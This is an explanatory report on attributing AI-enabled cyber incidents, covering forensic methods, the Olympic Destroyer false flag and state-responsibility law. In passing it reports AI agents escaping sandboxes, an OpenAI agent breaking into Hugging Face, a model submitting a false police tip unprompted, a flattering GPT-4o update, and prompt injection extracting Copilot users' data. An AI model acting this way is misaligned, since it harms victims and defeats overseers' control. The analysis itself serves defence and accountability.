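# Attributing AI-enabled incidents, and whether shared forensic standards aid stability

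## What it means to attribute an AI-enabled incident

Attribution means establishing who or what is responsible for a harmful event, with a stated degree of confidence. In computer security, it mostly means trying to find out who broke into a network and copied or destroyed data. Police forces, intelligence agencies and private security firms do this work. More and more of the cases they publish involve an AI system that wrote the attacker's code, ran part of the attack, or did something harmful that nobody had asked for.

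Lin points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, an essay for Stanford's Hoover Institution, that a victim who cannot find the machine doing the damage will struggle to stop it, and that nobody can punish an unidentified culprit, which makes the next attack harder to deter. A government that blames the wrong country may also retaliate against it.

An AI-enabled incident is an event that caused actual harm and in which an AI system was the tool, the actor or the target. *Name it to tame it*, a guide to terms from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, likewise uses "AI incident" for events that involve actual harm and "AI hazard" for those that involve only potential harm.

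### Tool, actor, target

The most familiar case is an attacker who uses AI as a tool. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 espionage campaign in which a group with suspected backing from the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), puts the AI system's share of the tactical hacking work at 80 to 90 per cent.

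AI systems also cause harm unprompted. These cases mostly involve AI agents, which PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes as systems that work on their own to handle tasks for people. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was having its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On one page, part of a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip. *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the tip ended up as spam and never reached the police. Hackmageddon's *Rogue AI Agents* (2026) is a running list of agents that escaped their sandbox (the closed environment in which developers run them), exceeded their mandate or acted without authorisation.

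Attackers can also target AI systems themselves. Many agents read e-mail and web pages and act on what they find, so an attacker can hide instructions there, a technique called prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a test of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, in which testers sent an e-mail containing malicious instructions and extracted a user's sensitive information without the user noticing. The OECD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Target Autonomous AI Agents and Enterprises* (2025) summarises findings by the security firm CrowdStrike that real intruders were also targeting companies' AI agents to steal credentials and plant malware.

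A single event can be more than one of these things. Suppose a browsing agent reads a poisoned web page and starts sending out somebody's private data. Chocron and colleagues class that as unintentional harm because they sort cases by the intention of the operator, meaning the person or organisation that deploys an agent and holds the account or machines it runs on. The operator in this case meant no harm, but whoever poisoned the page did. An investigator who traced the agent to its operator would have found another victim rather than the attacker.

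### Four questions inside "who did it?"

The trouble with the phrase "the attribution problem", as Clark and Landau argued in an early essay on internet attribution, is that it rolls several problems together: who owns a machine, where it stands, and which individual is actually responsible. Lin draws similar lines between the machine, the human being who pressed the keys, and the party ultimately responsible. With an AI agent there may be nobody at the keys, only an account holder who set it going, and the party ultimately responsible might be a paying client or a government. Four questions cover the ground better:

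- Which system acted? The answer is a particular model, together with the software that let it act.
- Which operator ran it?
- Who directed the operator? This could be an employer, a client or a commander, and sometimes it is nobody.
- Which state, if any, answers for it?

Technical attribution means linking traces of an incident to a particular system, operator or group. Political attribution is a government's decision to hold a state responsible, privately or in public, and it involves the law of state responsibility as well as evidence.

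Investigators can identify the AI system behind an incident without learning who ran it. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent uses a stolen password to log into a hospital's records system and copies forty thousand patient files. The hospital saves the agent's traffic and sends it to the model provider, the company that hosts the model and logs calls to it. The provider finds the matching session. Investigators now know which system acted, but not who ran it, because the account holder gave a false name and paid with a prepaid card.

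Four months later the police trace the card to a two-person IT firm, establishing that the firm was the operator. The partners admit the job and say a client ordered it over a messaging app, paid in cryptocurrency and never met them. The client's real name, found on one partner's old phone, belongs to an officer in a foreign intelligence service. The officer's government calls the theft a private venture by an employee who sold medical data on the side, and that may be true. The hospital's files, the provider's logs and the partner's phone cannot show whether it is, because the missing evidence concerns orders and budgets inside another state.

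Investigators may also find the answers in a different order. A friendly intelligence service might have overheard the officer's superiors planning the theft before anyone at the hospital noticed it. Investigators would then know which state was responsible, but not which model was used. Lin observes that technical forensics sometimes play only a minimal role in finding the responsible party.

Real cases have the same gaps. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, separate the questions of whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment, and do not treat a finding on one as proof of another. They rate the technical evidence on Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, as strong, but no public record shows which unit or commander authorised it. Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure,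 is nearly the reverse. The US cyber agency CISA attributed it to China, although the intruders avoided leaving distinctive traces by using tools already on their victims' networks. Malik and colleagues first ask which *state's* system acted. That question suits weapons that governments field but fits the hospital case poorly, because the model there came from a commercial provider with no part in the theft.

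Several companies can be behind a single AI system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, uses the vocabulary of the European Union's AI Act. A deployer uses the system under its own authority, a provider puts it on the market under its own name, and an upstream provider supplied the component through which the harm came. A bank's chatbot, bought from a software firm that rents its model from an AI laboratory, involves all three. The Act's "deployer" is narrower than "operator" because it excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a hobbyist operating an agent alone.

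When an AI agent causes harm unprompted, the answer to "who directed the operator?" may be that nobody did. That finding needs evidence like any other, because an operator who ordered an attack has a strong incentive to claim that the agent acted alone.

### What the public record holds

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a dataset built by the security writer Daniel Miessler, listed 289 reported cyberattacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which somebody states or credibly suspects that the attackers used AI. Five date from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. Each entry covers a single operation that an AI company, security firm, government agency or journalist has written up publicly, and includes a grade for the strength of the evidence that AI was involved.

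| Grade | What the evidence looks like | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that attackers used AI, with support such as provider records, recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model | 146 |
| Strong | A credible firm or agency infers AI use from what the attackers left behind, such as code in a language model's style | 110 |
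| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

Half the entries are confirmed, but far fewer are corroborated. Of all the entries, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. Even if all 57 are confirmed, at least 89 other confirmed entries lack a second independent publisher. This is not necessarily a sign of poor work, because a provider that finds an attack in its own logs may be the only party able to see the AI's role.

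The grades are also narrower than attribution, since "Confirmed" means that attackers used AI but does not identify them. In 170 of the 289 entries (59%), the reports do not name the model, so the public cannot tell which system was involved.

The dataset comes with a warning that it counts published reports, "which is not the same as what happened". Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, adds that some cases are certainly missing and others wrong. The rise from 80 to 177 therefore reflects both more attacks and more people looking for them, in unknown proportions. The dataset probably undercounts attacks that use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run privately, because no provider has logs of them to report from. The Paris Peace Forum's *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) finds that malicious activity is moving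 towards such models.

### Detection, explanation and liability

Three other tasks sit close enough to attribution that people confuse them with it.

A defender can detect and contain an intrusion effectively without knowing whose AI agent is responsible. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and began reconstructing the agent's steps. OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its evaluation. Chocron and colleagues stress that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI, and attribution came only when the two investigations came together.

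Explaining an incident means establishing why a system failed. Ezell and colleagues look for causes in the system (its training data, its standing instructions), in the context (a poisoned web page, an ambiguous request) and in the agent's own errors of observation or decision. Their example of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shows that an incident can be attributed without being explained. In April 2025 an update made the model excessively flattering. Everybody knew that OpenAI had released the update, but the company could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly. In the hospital case, by contrast, the agent did exactly what its operators wanted, so there is no failure to explain and the only difficulty is finding the operators.

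Attribution gives a court facts, but the court must still decide who is liable, and so who pays or goes to prison. Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, reports a security expert's view that companies should face criminal charges when their AI hacks. However, criminal law usually requires intent, and Malik and colleagues note that an autonomous system can carry out an attack but cannot form a criminal intention. A commander who fielded it may have had no warning of the harm. Knowing who owns an agent does not settle fault either. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studies agents that act for owners and deal with other people. It leaves open who is at fault when someone other than the owner made the harmful request, and finds that responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers when agents trigger one another.

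Older writing on attribution mostly set accidents aside. Lin's essay treats attribution as a concern that arises once investigators suspect foul play. AI agents make it hard to keep accidents separate, because someone harmed by a misconfigured agent needs to find its operator as urgently as a theft victim needs to find the thief, and at first neither can tell whether the harm was accidental or deliberate.

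### Forensic standards

A forensic standard is a set of agreed rules for handling evidence, and it has three layers.

Attribution starts with collecting and preserving evidence, because investigators cannot assess a log that its owner has deleted. Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used, and let investigators see them on request. Today different parties hold different parts of the evidence. According to the Paris Peace Forum, model developers see what attackers ask a model to do but seldom whether it worked, network security firms see the traffic but not the prompts, and makers of security software for individual devices see the damage but cannot tell whether AI was involved. The Forum adds that no agreed standard yet exists for flagging a cyber incident as AI-related.

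Weighing the evidence produces a judgement with a level of confidence. The three grades in *AI Hacking Incidents* are a small working example. Another is the test that Malik and colleagues propose for technical attribution, which requires several independent traces to point to the same state. Investigators who share every log can still reach different judgements if one treats a provider's word as proof and another does not.

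Reporting determines what investigators tell others and in what form. *Whose Risks Count?* marks each party to an incident as named, described or unknown, where "described" covers a phrase such as "a US regional bank". For the hospital theft in its early weeks, this scheme would mark the provider as named and the operator as unknown, which is more useful than a headline about an "AI attack". Reporting can fail even when the other layers have worked. For example, a government may weigh its evidence carefully and then publish only the conclusion.

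### Stability

Stability means that states have little reason to attack, to retaliate wrongly or to escalate during a crisis.

Deterrence works before an attack, when a government considering one holds back because it expects the victim to identify and punish it. Lin argues that deterrence in cyberspace doesn't require certainty, because an attacker can never be fully confident of staying hidden, and that this risk makes deterrence possible. The victim need not publish its proof, as long as the attacker believes the victim will find out.

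Restraint after an incident means not striking before knowing who or what caused it. If railway signals fail in one of two countries in a border dispute, its leaders have to decide whether the neighbour did it, criminals did, or a contractor's agent misread an instruction. The Paris Peace Forum warns that AI strains deterrence and shortens the time for decisions, which raises the risk of a premature reaction. It cites a median of 72 minutes between break-in and data theft in the fastest intrusions. By comparison, the hospital investigators needed four months to find their operator.

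An attribution procedure that takes three weeks to reach a careful answer can still deter attackers, because they expect to be identified eventually. It is much less useful to a minister who has to decide by morning, unless it can also produce an early, credible statement of what nobody knows yet.

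## Technical attribution: from traces to a group of attackers

Investigators seldom find anything in a victim's network that identifies a person, so most technical attribution consists of comparing the intrusion with earlier ones to judge whether the same people were probably responsible. The result is usually a label such as APT 41, which security firms use for one set of attackers across many incidents. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a skilled group that keeps coming back.) Kazakova, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022), in *'Unpacking' technical attribution and challenges for ensuring stability in cyberspace*, warn that such a label does not lead police to specific people.

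### Collecting the traces

Intruders change any computer they take over by creating files, triggering log entries and generating network traffic. Analysts first preserve these traces by copying disks and memory and saving logs before the system overwrites them. Intruders can erase traces on the machines they control, but Kazakova and colleagues point out that some records are out of their reach, such as those held by the victim's internet provider.

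Analysts extract indicators of compromise from these copies, which are traces such as a network address, a file or an account, and look for matches in their own archives and in published reports. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (2025) reports that after the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, analysts found malware, domain names and network addresses that matched earlier North Korean campaigns.

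Attackers can easily replace most indicators of compromise (IOCs), since renting a new server takes minutes. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) describes how security researchers have therefore turned to attackers' habits, which are harder to change.

### Comparing an intrusion with earlier ones

If two attacks use the same server at the same time, analysts usually infer that one owner is behind both. They can sometimes link attacks that use different servers, because a group may keep buying from the same reseller and setting up its machines in the same way. Kazakova and colleagues add that these habits occasionally let analysts find a group's server before the group has used it.

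When malware that a group wrote for its own use appears in two incidents, it is strong evidence that the same group was behind both. Working routines are also strong evidence. Because large groups need fixed procedures so that staff can stand in for one another, an analyst may recognise the same commands, typed in the same order, on each newly compromised machine.

Other comparisons concern the attackers more than their software. Their choice of victims can reveal what information they want. Anvilogic, a security firm, summarises research on a group now called Phantom Taurus that targets governments and telecoms companies, often at the time of major regional events. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI agents in security work, counts language and cultural traces as evidence, such as the wording of a fraudulent e-mail or a programmer's comments in the code. If operators type commands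 from nine to six in one country's time zone for months and stop on its public holidays, they probably live there. Working hours are harder to fake than the date stamp on a file, because the whole team would have to work night shifts for months.

Each firm sees only part of the evidence, as with AI-enabled incidents, so analysts depend on one another's published reports to link traces to a group of attackers.

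### Two ways to order the evidence

*The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) gave analysts a common form for recording what they find. They record each step in an attack as an event with four core features: an adversary, a capability (the tools and techniques), an infrastructure and a victim. They also attach a separate confidence value to each feature. For example, a record might list a server address with high confidence and a piece of malware with medium confidence, but leave the adversary blank, as is normal at the start of an investigation.

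The four features form the corners of a diamond, and analysts follow its edges from one feature to the next. They can trace a piece of malware to the server it contacts, then use the server to find other victims whose machines contacted it. Caltagirone and colleagues call this pivoting. Analysts can use the features that are still unknown to decide what to look for next.

To turn single events into a group of attackers, analysts work through six steps:

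1. They state the question, such as which intrusions one adversary probably carried out.
2. They choose the features that bear on it and give each a weight.
3. They sort the known events into groups by those features.
4. They add new events as they arrive.
5. They study the groups for an answer to the question.
6. They redraw the groups when they discover mistakes.

In one worked example, Caltagirone and colleagues sort 17 events and chains of events by shared network address, shared malware and a common three-step routine. They get three groups and leave two events and one chain unassigned. A sound method has to allow some intrusions to remain unassigned, because otherwise analysts will force each one that doesn't fit into the nearest familiar group.

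MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of what attackers do, run by the American non-profit MITRE. It lists tactics, which are an attacker's immediate goals, such as keeping access to a machine after it restarts, and the techniques used to reach each goal. It also profiles known groups, with the techniques and software that public reports connect to them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the current version covers 182 groups and 971 pieces of software, and the part on company networks has 15 tactics and 227 techniques.

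*MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), written by the catalogue's designers, advises against attributing an intrusion to a group just because its profile best fits the techniques used. Many groups use the same techniques, so the paper recommends that analysts draw on all four corners of the diamond model.

### Why counting matches misleads

Suppose analysts suspect group A of an intrusion. Before looking at the traces, they put the probability at 10 per cent, perhaps because A is one of ten groups that target such companies. They then find three traces that match A's earlier operations: a program that installs malware, an encryption routine and an unusual server setting. Each is five times as likely to appear if A did it as if somebody else did.

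The calculation is easiest in odds. A probability of 10 per cent means odds of 1 to 9, and each independent trace multiplies the odds by 5. Three traces give odds of 125 to 9, or a probability of about 93 per cent (125/134).

If all three traces instead come from one leaked toolkit that several groups have copied, anyone who uses it leaves all three, so the second and third traces add no evidence once the analysts have found the first. The odds rise only once, to 5 to 9, which is a probability of 5/14, or about 36 per cent. The analysts have the same three matches in both cases, so whether they should name A depends on where the traces came from, not only on how many match.

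Attack groups often share tools and techniques. Saha and colleagues found Mimikatz, a free program for stealing passwords from a computer's memory, in the profiles of 46 groups. Of the 152 groups then in ATT&CK, 79 got victims to open a malicious file. If group A is one of the 79, and all of them do this every time, finding such a file less than doubles the odds that A was responsible. TA459 and APT12 each had five recorded techniques and shared three, which made them one of the twelve most similar pairs in the catalogue, but all three techniques were common, including malicious e-mail attachments.

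Saha and colleagues then counted the groups that had a technique or software no other group used. In ATT&CK, 34 per cent had a unique technique and 73 per cent had unique software. In Malpedia, a larger public catalogue of malware, 24 per cent had unique software. When the researchers merged both catalogues and added the software flaws that each group exploits, 64 per cent of 807 groups still had no unique technique, software or exploited flaw.

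Thin records account for much of that last figure. The merged catalogues record no behaviour at all for 389 of the 807 groups, and 291 (70 per cent) of the other 418 have a recorded behaviour that no other group shares. Fuller records would not necessarily help, though, because some behaviours look unique only until another report links them to a second group. For example, APT28 was the only group in ATT&CK credited with flooding networks with traffic, which is an ordinary form of attack.

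Mistakes also compound, because if analysts wrongly assign an intrusion to group A, its tools enter A's profile, and the next intrusion with those tools looks like A's work too. Analysts can easily make the first mistake when several intruders are inside a prominent victim's network at once. Kazakova and colleagues think that a single wrong assignment can distort the shared record for years. They also report that different groups working for the same sponsor share tools, and that more attackers now use only open-source software. AI may weaken the method further, and *Synthetic APTs* (2026) questions whether groups will keep recognisable toolkits once AI systems run the attacks.

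### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, attackers released malware that wiped data from thousands of computers. The Games' website reportedly went down, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their wifi. Security firms looked for matches with earlier malware and found too many. The table lists the candidate matches reviewed by Talos, the research group of the network company Cisco, and one match that Kaspersky found.

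| Suspect | What matched | Why the match was weak |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, a North Korean group | A file name close to one from a bank theft; a routine that wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files; identical build data in the file | Public reports had described the file name and the routine; the build data turned out to be a forgery |
| APT3 | 18.5 per cent of the code, shared with APT3's password-stealing tool | APT3 had built that tool on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
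| APT10 | A function for generating encryption keys, which analysts had seen only in APT10's malware | It was a single function |
| The makers of NotPetya, a destructive worm of 2017 | Code derived from Mimikatz; the same ways of spreading and of passing on stolen passwords | Other attackers could use the same methods |

Talos concluded that the evidence was contradictory and that nobody could name the attackers from the malware alone.

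The Lazarus match looked by far the best. Comparing code had a good record. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, recalls that a shared wiping function had helped BAE researchers connect the theft from Bangladesh's central bank to North Korea. Kaspersky then found apparently stronger evidence in the Rich header of the part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files. Microsoft's programming tools add this small block of data to the programs they produce, and it lists the tools and versions used. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as saying that the header matched known Lazarus malware completely and matched no other file in its collection.

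Kaspersky has given two accounts of what happened next. In its press announcement, its researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible, and doubted this only when the motive and the evidence from a hacked site in South Korea did not fit. On Securelist, the company's research blog, the analysts write that the match seemed too good to be true from the day they found it. In both accounts, they then checked the header against the rest of the file.

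The header did not match the program. It listed components from Visual Studio 6, an old Microsoft programming package, but the program referred to a Windows library newer than Visual Studio 6 and began with startup code that only the 2010 version produces. When the analysts rebuilt nearly identical code with the 2010 version, they got an entirely different header. Somebody had copied the Lazarus header into the file by hand.

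The analysts also found another copy of the wiper, built at 10:42 on the day of the ceremony, less than two hours after the attack on hotels in Pyeongchang. This copy had a genuine header and lacked the other version's sixty-minute delay before shutdown, so its makers were probably in a hurry and forgot to forge the header. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) reports a cruder inconsistency. Lazarus protected its malware with passwords of more than thirty characters, but the password here was "123".

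This evidence showed that Lazarus was being framed, but not by whom. In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), two of them developed parts of Olympic Destroyer. The law firm Alston & Bird notes that the indictment accuses the hackers of writing the code to look like Lazarus's work. No court has tested these accusations. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* reports that reused infrastructure exposed the attackers.

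The same indictment covers NotPetya. If the prosecutors are right, Talos's February 2018 review included the correct lead, a similarity to NotPetya, among the wrong ones, but it was less striking than the planted match with Lazarus.

A possible forger changes the earlier calculation. Suppose A leaves each of the three traces in half of its operations and other groups leave each in a tenth of theirs, which gives the ratio of five. Suppose also that, before anyone looks at the evidence, there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody is imitating A and will plant all three. Once all three traces are found, the probability that A did it is about 53 per cent, down from 93 in the earlier calculation, and the probability of an imitator has risen from 1 per cent to about 43. This is because A leaves all three traces in only one operation out of eight, while an imitator leaves them every time. A complete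 and unique match therefore calls for extra checks, especially if the original traces are public and easy to copy.

The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, argues that false flags are meant more to make the public doubt any accusation that follows than to deceive intelligence services, which have other sources.

### Testing rivals and stating confidence

Every investigation should include the kind of check Kaspersky ran on the header. Analysts list the rival explanations, including that somebody is framing the suspect, and look for evidence that would differ between them. A forged header would match Lazarus just as a genuine one would, so the match can't distinguish the two, but analysts can check whether the header fits the rest of the file.

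Some firms have turned this into a formal procedure. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* grades evidence with a letter and a number, a scheme adapted from the Admiralty System. The letter, from A to F, rates the source, and the number, from 1 to 6, rates how credible the information is as a link to the attacker. A single network address gets D4 by default, meaning a source that is not usually reliable and a doubtful link. A custom program for loading malware gets A2. Analysts may not adjust these scores during a case, so they cannot raise the score of a clue they favour. They then spread the evidence over the four corners of the diamond and build the strongest alternative explanation they can. They can raise their confidence only if they rule it out.

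The fixed scores keep analysts consistent, but they do not show whether two clues have the same origin. Three A2 traces from one stolen toolkit would look like strong evidence. Protection against this mistake has to come from the other steps, above all from requiring evidence in several corners of the diamond, because someone who steals a group's malware does not automatically gain access to its servers or choose the same victims.

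Firms also wait before giving a group of attackers a permanent name. TrendAI gives an unresolved cluster a provisional label such as SHADOW-EARTH-007, in which "Earth" stands for espionage, and a review board must approve any permanent name. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tracks activity first as a cluster, then as a temporary group, and finally as a named attacker. According to HEAL Security, two related events are enough for a cluster, but a temporary group requires at least six months of observation.

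Analysts usually state a level of confidence when they publish. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts a scale from the US intelligence community, reserves "high confidence" for judgements with sound reasoning, consistent high-quality reporting from several sources, few gaps and few assumptions. The level describes how well supported a judgement is and does not translate into a percentage, and readers cannot assume that two firms mean the same thing by it. It also applies only to the particular claim being made. Talos, for example, had only moderate confidence that Olympic Destroyer was the malware used at the Games, which is a separate question from who wrote it.

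### What the traces cannot show

With good evidence, technical attribution can establish how the intruders got in, what they took or destroyed, which tools and servers they used, and whether the same group probably carried out earlier attacks. It is much less reliable for identifying the group's members and who pays them, as the hospital case showed. Caltagirone and colleagues add that one customer may hire several operators with different tools.

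The missing evidence mostly lies outside the victim's network. Private firms usually have no legal power to trace who paid for the attackers' servers. Police can demand payment and account records, and intelligence services can intercept messages or recruit an informant, but the agencies with the best sources are often the least willing to reveal them. Attribution also draws on history and geopolitics, according to Lin's Hoover Institution essay. Private firms can now buy some of the evidence that only governments used to specialise in collecting. Kazakova and colleagues mention companies that sell raw network data from around the world, in which a defender may see the attackers connecting to their own servers.

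The Olympic Destroyer charges drew on help from other governments and private companies. The Justice Department thanked authorities in Ukraine, South Korea, New Zealand and Georgia, the British intelligence services, and Google, Cisco, Facebook and Twitter. A 2021 study of EU sanctions by SWP, a German foreign policy institute, looked at five large cases, including NotPetya, and found that European attributions were slow and relied on intelligence from NATO partners.

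*Rising From the Ashes* estimates that a single well-supported attribution report takes weeks of concentrated analyst work, and suggests that AI agents could gather and cross-check the evidence for a fraction of the cost. The calendar time is longer. EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, shows that most public attributions come within four months of the start of an incident, though some take 50 months or more. Those figures include attackers who claim their own attacks, which shortens the typical delay. Official and legal attributions tend to be slower. Caution also adds delay. Unit 42 published its cluster for Phantom Taurus in June 2023, made it a temporary group in May 2024, and gave it a formal name only later.

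Kaspersky's analysts noticed the match between Olympic Destroyer and Lazarus four days after the attack. It took them about four weeks to publish proof that the match was forged, and it took prosecutors 32 months to charge anyone.

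## Political attribution: from a group of attackers to a state

A government that wants to accuse another state must link a label such as APT 41 to an army unit or a ministry, then decide whether to say so in public. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), by Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan, divides this work into three levels. At the tactical level, analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. At the operational level, they combine those findings with other intelligence, including on the political situation at the time, to work out what kind of operation it was and who could have mounted it. At the strategic level, leaders ask who was responsible, what they wanted and how to respond. Rid and Buchanan treat communication as a further task, because officials must also choose what to publish and when.

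On this account, attribution is a way of reducing uncertainty, and how far a government pursues it depends on what is at stake. Banks argues in *The Bumpy Road to a Meaningful International Law of Cyber Attribution* that the stakes depend first on the damage done. A government will put its best analysts on an attack that blacks out a city and may hardly look into a defaced website. When it accuses nobody, outsiders cannot tell whether it lacks evidence or prefers to keep quiet.

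### When a state answers for hackers

The main legal rules are in the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, finished in 2001. Under Article 4, any act of a state organ counts as the state's act. Armies and intelligence services are organs, so if serving officers carried out an intrusion, the accuser need not show that a minister approved it. Under Article 8, the acts of outsiders, including contractors and criminal gangs, count as the state's only if they acted on its instructions or under its direction or control.

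Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice required "effective control" over the particular operation. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that this test is demanding, since the court did not consider it enough to finance, organise and equip a force, select its targets and plan its operations. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted "overall control" in *Tadić*, and some lawyers want to apply this looser test to hackers.

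*Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) collects essays by American and Chinese scholars, written jointly for the Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. In it, Fan Yang, a lawyer at Xiamen University, objects that the tribunal limited overall control to organised, hierarchical groups such as militias. Many hacking groups are much more loosely organised.

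Suppose a ministry pays a criminal gang a monthly fee and supplies its malware, and the gang shuts down a foreign port. If the gang acted on its own initiative, the shutdown is not the state's act under the effective-control test, although the state may still have broken the law by supplying the malware. If investigators find a message in which an official tells the gang to attack the port, the shutdown is the state's act, because the gang was following an instruction.

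An accuser who cannot prove that a state instructed or controlled the attackers may instead argue that it breached its duty of due diligence. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by an international group of legal experts, holds that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for cyber operations that seriously harm other states. Fan Yang stresses that a state that breaches this duty is responsible for its own failure to act, not for the attack, so the victim's response must be milder. The victim must also show that the operation would have been unlawful if the state itself had carried it out.

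These rules need little change when an AI system does the hacking. Nayak and colleagues note that neither article depends on whether a human or a machine acted. They propose treaty language that would make a state responsible for harm an autonomous system does within the limits of its authorisation, even if no human chose the target. The state could escape responsibility only by showing that it had kept the system under close human control and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits.

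### How much proof an accuser needs

International law has no fixed standard of proof for cyber accusations. According to Banks, the Tallinn experts could agree only that states must act as reasonable states would in similar circumstances, considering how reliable, direct and specific their information is. Good human intelligence can make up for weak technical evidence. The experts also thought that a graver accusation calls for more confidence, but that a state under devastating attack may act on less evidence than one suffering mere disruption. These two principles conflict in the worst attacks, and the Tallinn Manual has no formula for weighing them.

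A state that suffers an attack may take countermeasures, which are responses that would otherwise break international law, to make the responsible state stop. If it targets the wrong state, it commits a wrongful act itself, however reasonable its judgement was. If it waits until it is sure, the attack may be over and the response may look like punishment, which the law forbids. Banks concludes that cautious governments will fall back on lawful but unfriendly steps, such as protests and economic sanctions, which are unlikely to deter anyone.

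Governments also disagree about whether an accuser must publish its proof. In 2016 Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts" and has no legal obligation to reveal its evidence before responding. Britain takes the same position. China and Russia have insisted since 2015 that accusers must substantiate their claims, and a UN expert group wrote that year that accusations "should be substantiated", without specifying how. The American position is stronger under current law. The Tallinn experts saw value in a duty to disclose but found too little state practice to establish one.

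Fan Yang wants the law to require accusers to meet roughly the "clear and convincing" standard and to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check. That standard is above the balance of probabilities and below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Critics reply that most accusations never reach a court and that gathering publishable proof takes time. Yang accepts that speed matters, but he does not think it excuses an accusation with no evidence.

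### Why governments accuse, and why they stay silent

American officials most often explain public accusations as deterrence, according to a survey of fifteen career officials and professionals cited by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment in the same volume. Some hope that embarrassment will make a government give up a whole category of operations. Another hope is that individual hackers will think twice once an indictment could stop them travelling or getting a respectable job, and that their employers will have to spend money on better security. Bateman reports that most American experts doubt that naming and shaming alone changes national policy, which is why Washington usually combines it with sanctions or criminal charges.

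A government may also want to warn potential victims, who pay more attention to a technical bulletin when it names a hostile state. Accusations can show what a government considers unacceptable, and joint ones help allies agree on a common view. In 2021, when the United States blamed China's Ministry of State Security for a series of intrusions, NATO condemned Chinese cyber activity for the first time. Leaders also look weak at home if they say nothing after a serious attack, especially if a security firm or a leak names the culprit first.

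Governments that stay silent are often protecting their sources. An accusation can show the attackers how investigators caught them, and it can create pressure for a harsher response than the government wants. It may also spoil negotiations on something more important, or set a precedent for naming the accuser's own hackers. After intruders stole personnel records from the US government in 2015, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, named China as the leading suspect but added that American spies would have done the same given the chance.

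Evidence on the effects of political attribution is limited. The most cited success is a September 2015 agreement in which China and the United States promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial gain. It followed the American indictment of five Chinese officers in 2014 and a threat of sanctions. Officials and security firms then reported a drop in Chinese espionage against American targets, but the espionage later returned to its earlier level. Many American analysts credit the pressure, while Xu Manshu, a Chinese contributor to the volume, credits direct talks between the two leaders' envoys. The two explanations could both be true, since the pressure may have made the talks urgent.

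Researchers cannot settle the matter by counting attacks, because most operations never become public. Bateman also points out that the United States has not suffered a catastrophic cyberattack, which may be because some deterrence works or for other reasons. His finding on accuracy is firmer. He found no case in which a US government attribution to a foreign state later proved wrong, though he adds that only classified records could confirm this.

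### NotPetya: from accusation to indictment

In June 2017 the NotPetya worm spread from Ukraine around the world. Malik and colleagues put the damage at about $10 billion across 65 countries. On 15 February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military in a four-sentence statement that contained no technical evidence. Britain made the same accusation, and Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand followed within a week.

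Xu Manshu argues that a joint accusation looks more credible but adds no proof. That depends on whether the governments investigated separately. If all six relied on the same intelligence, their statements amount to one piece of evidence, just as three traces from one leaked toolkit do. Outsiders could not tell from the published statements whether the six had investigated separately.

The White House called the attack "reckless" but did not claim that Russia had broken any particular rule of international law. Bateman suggests that Washington may not have been ready to bind itself to such a rule.

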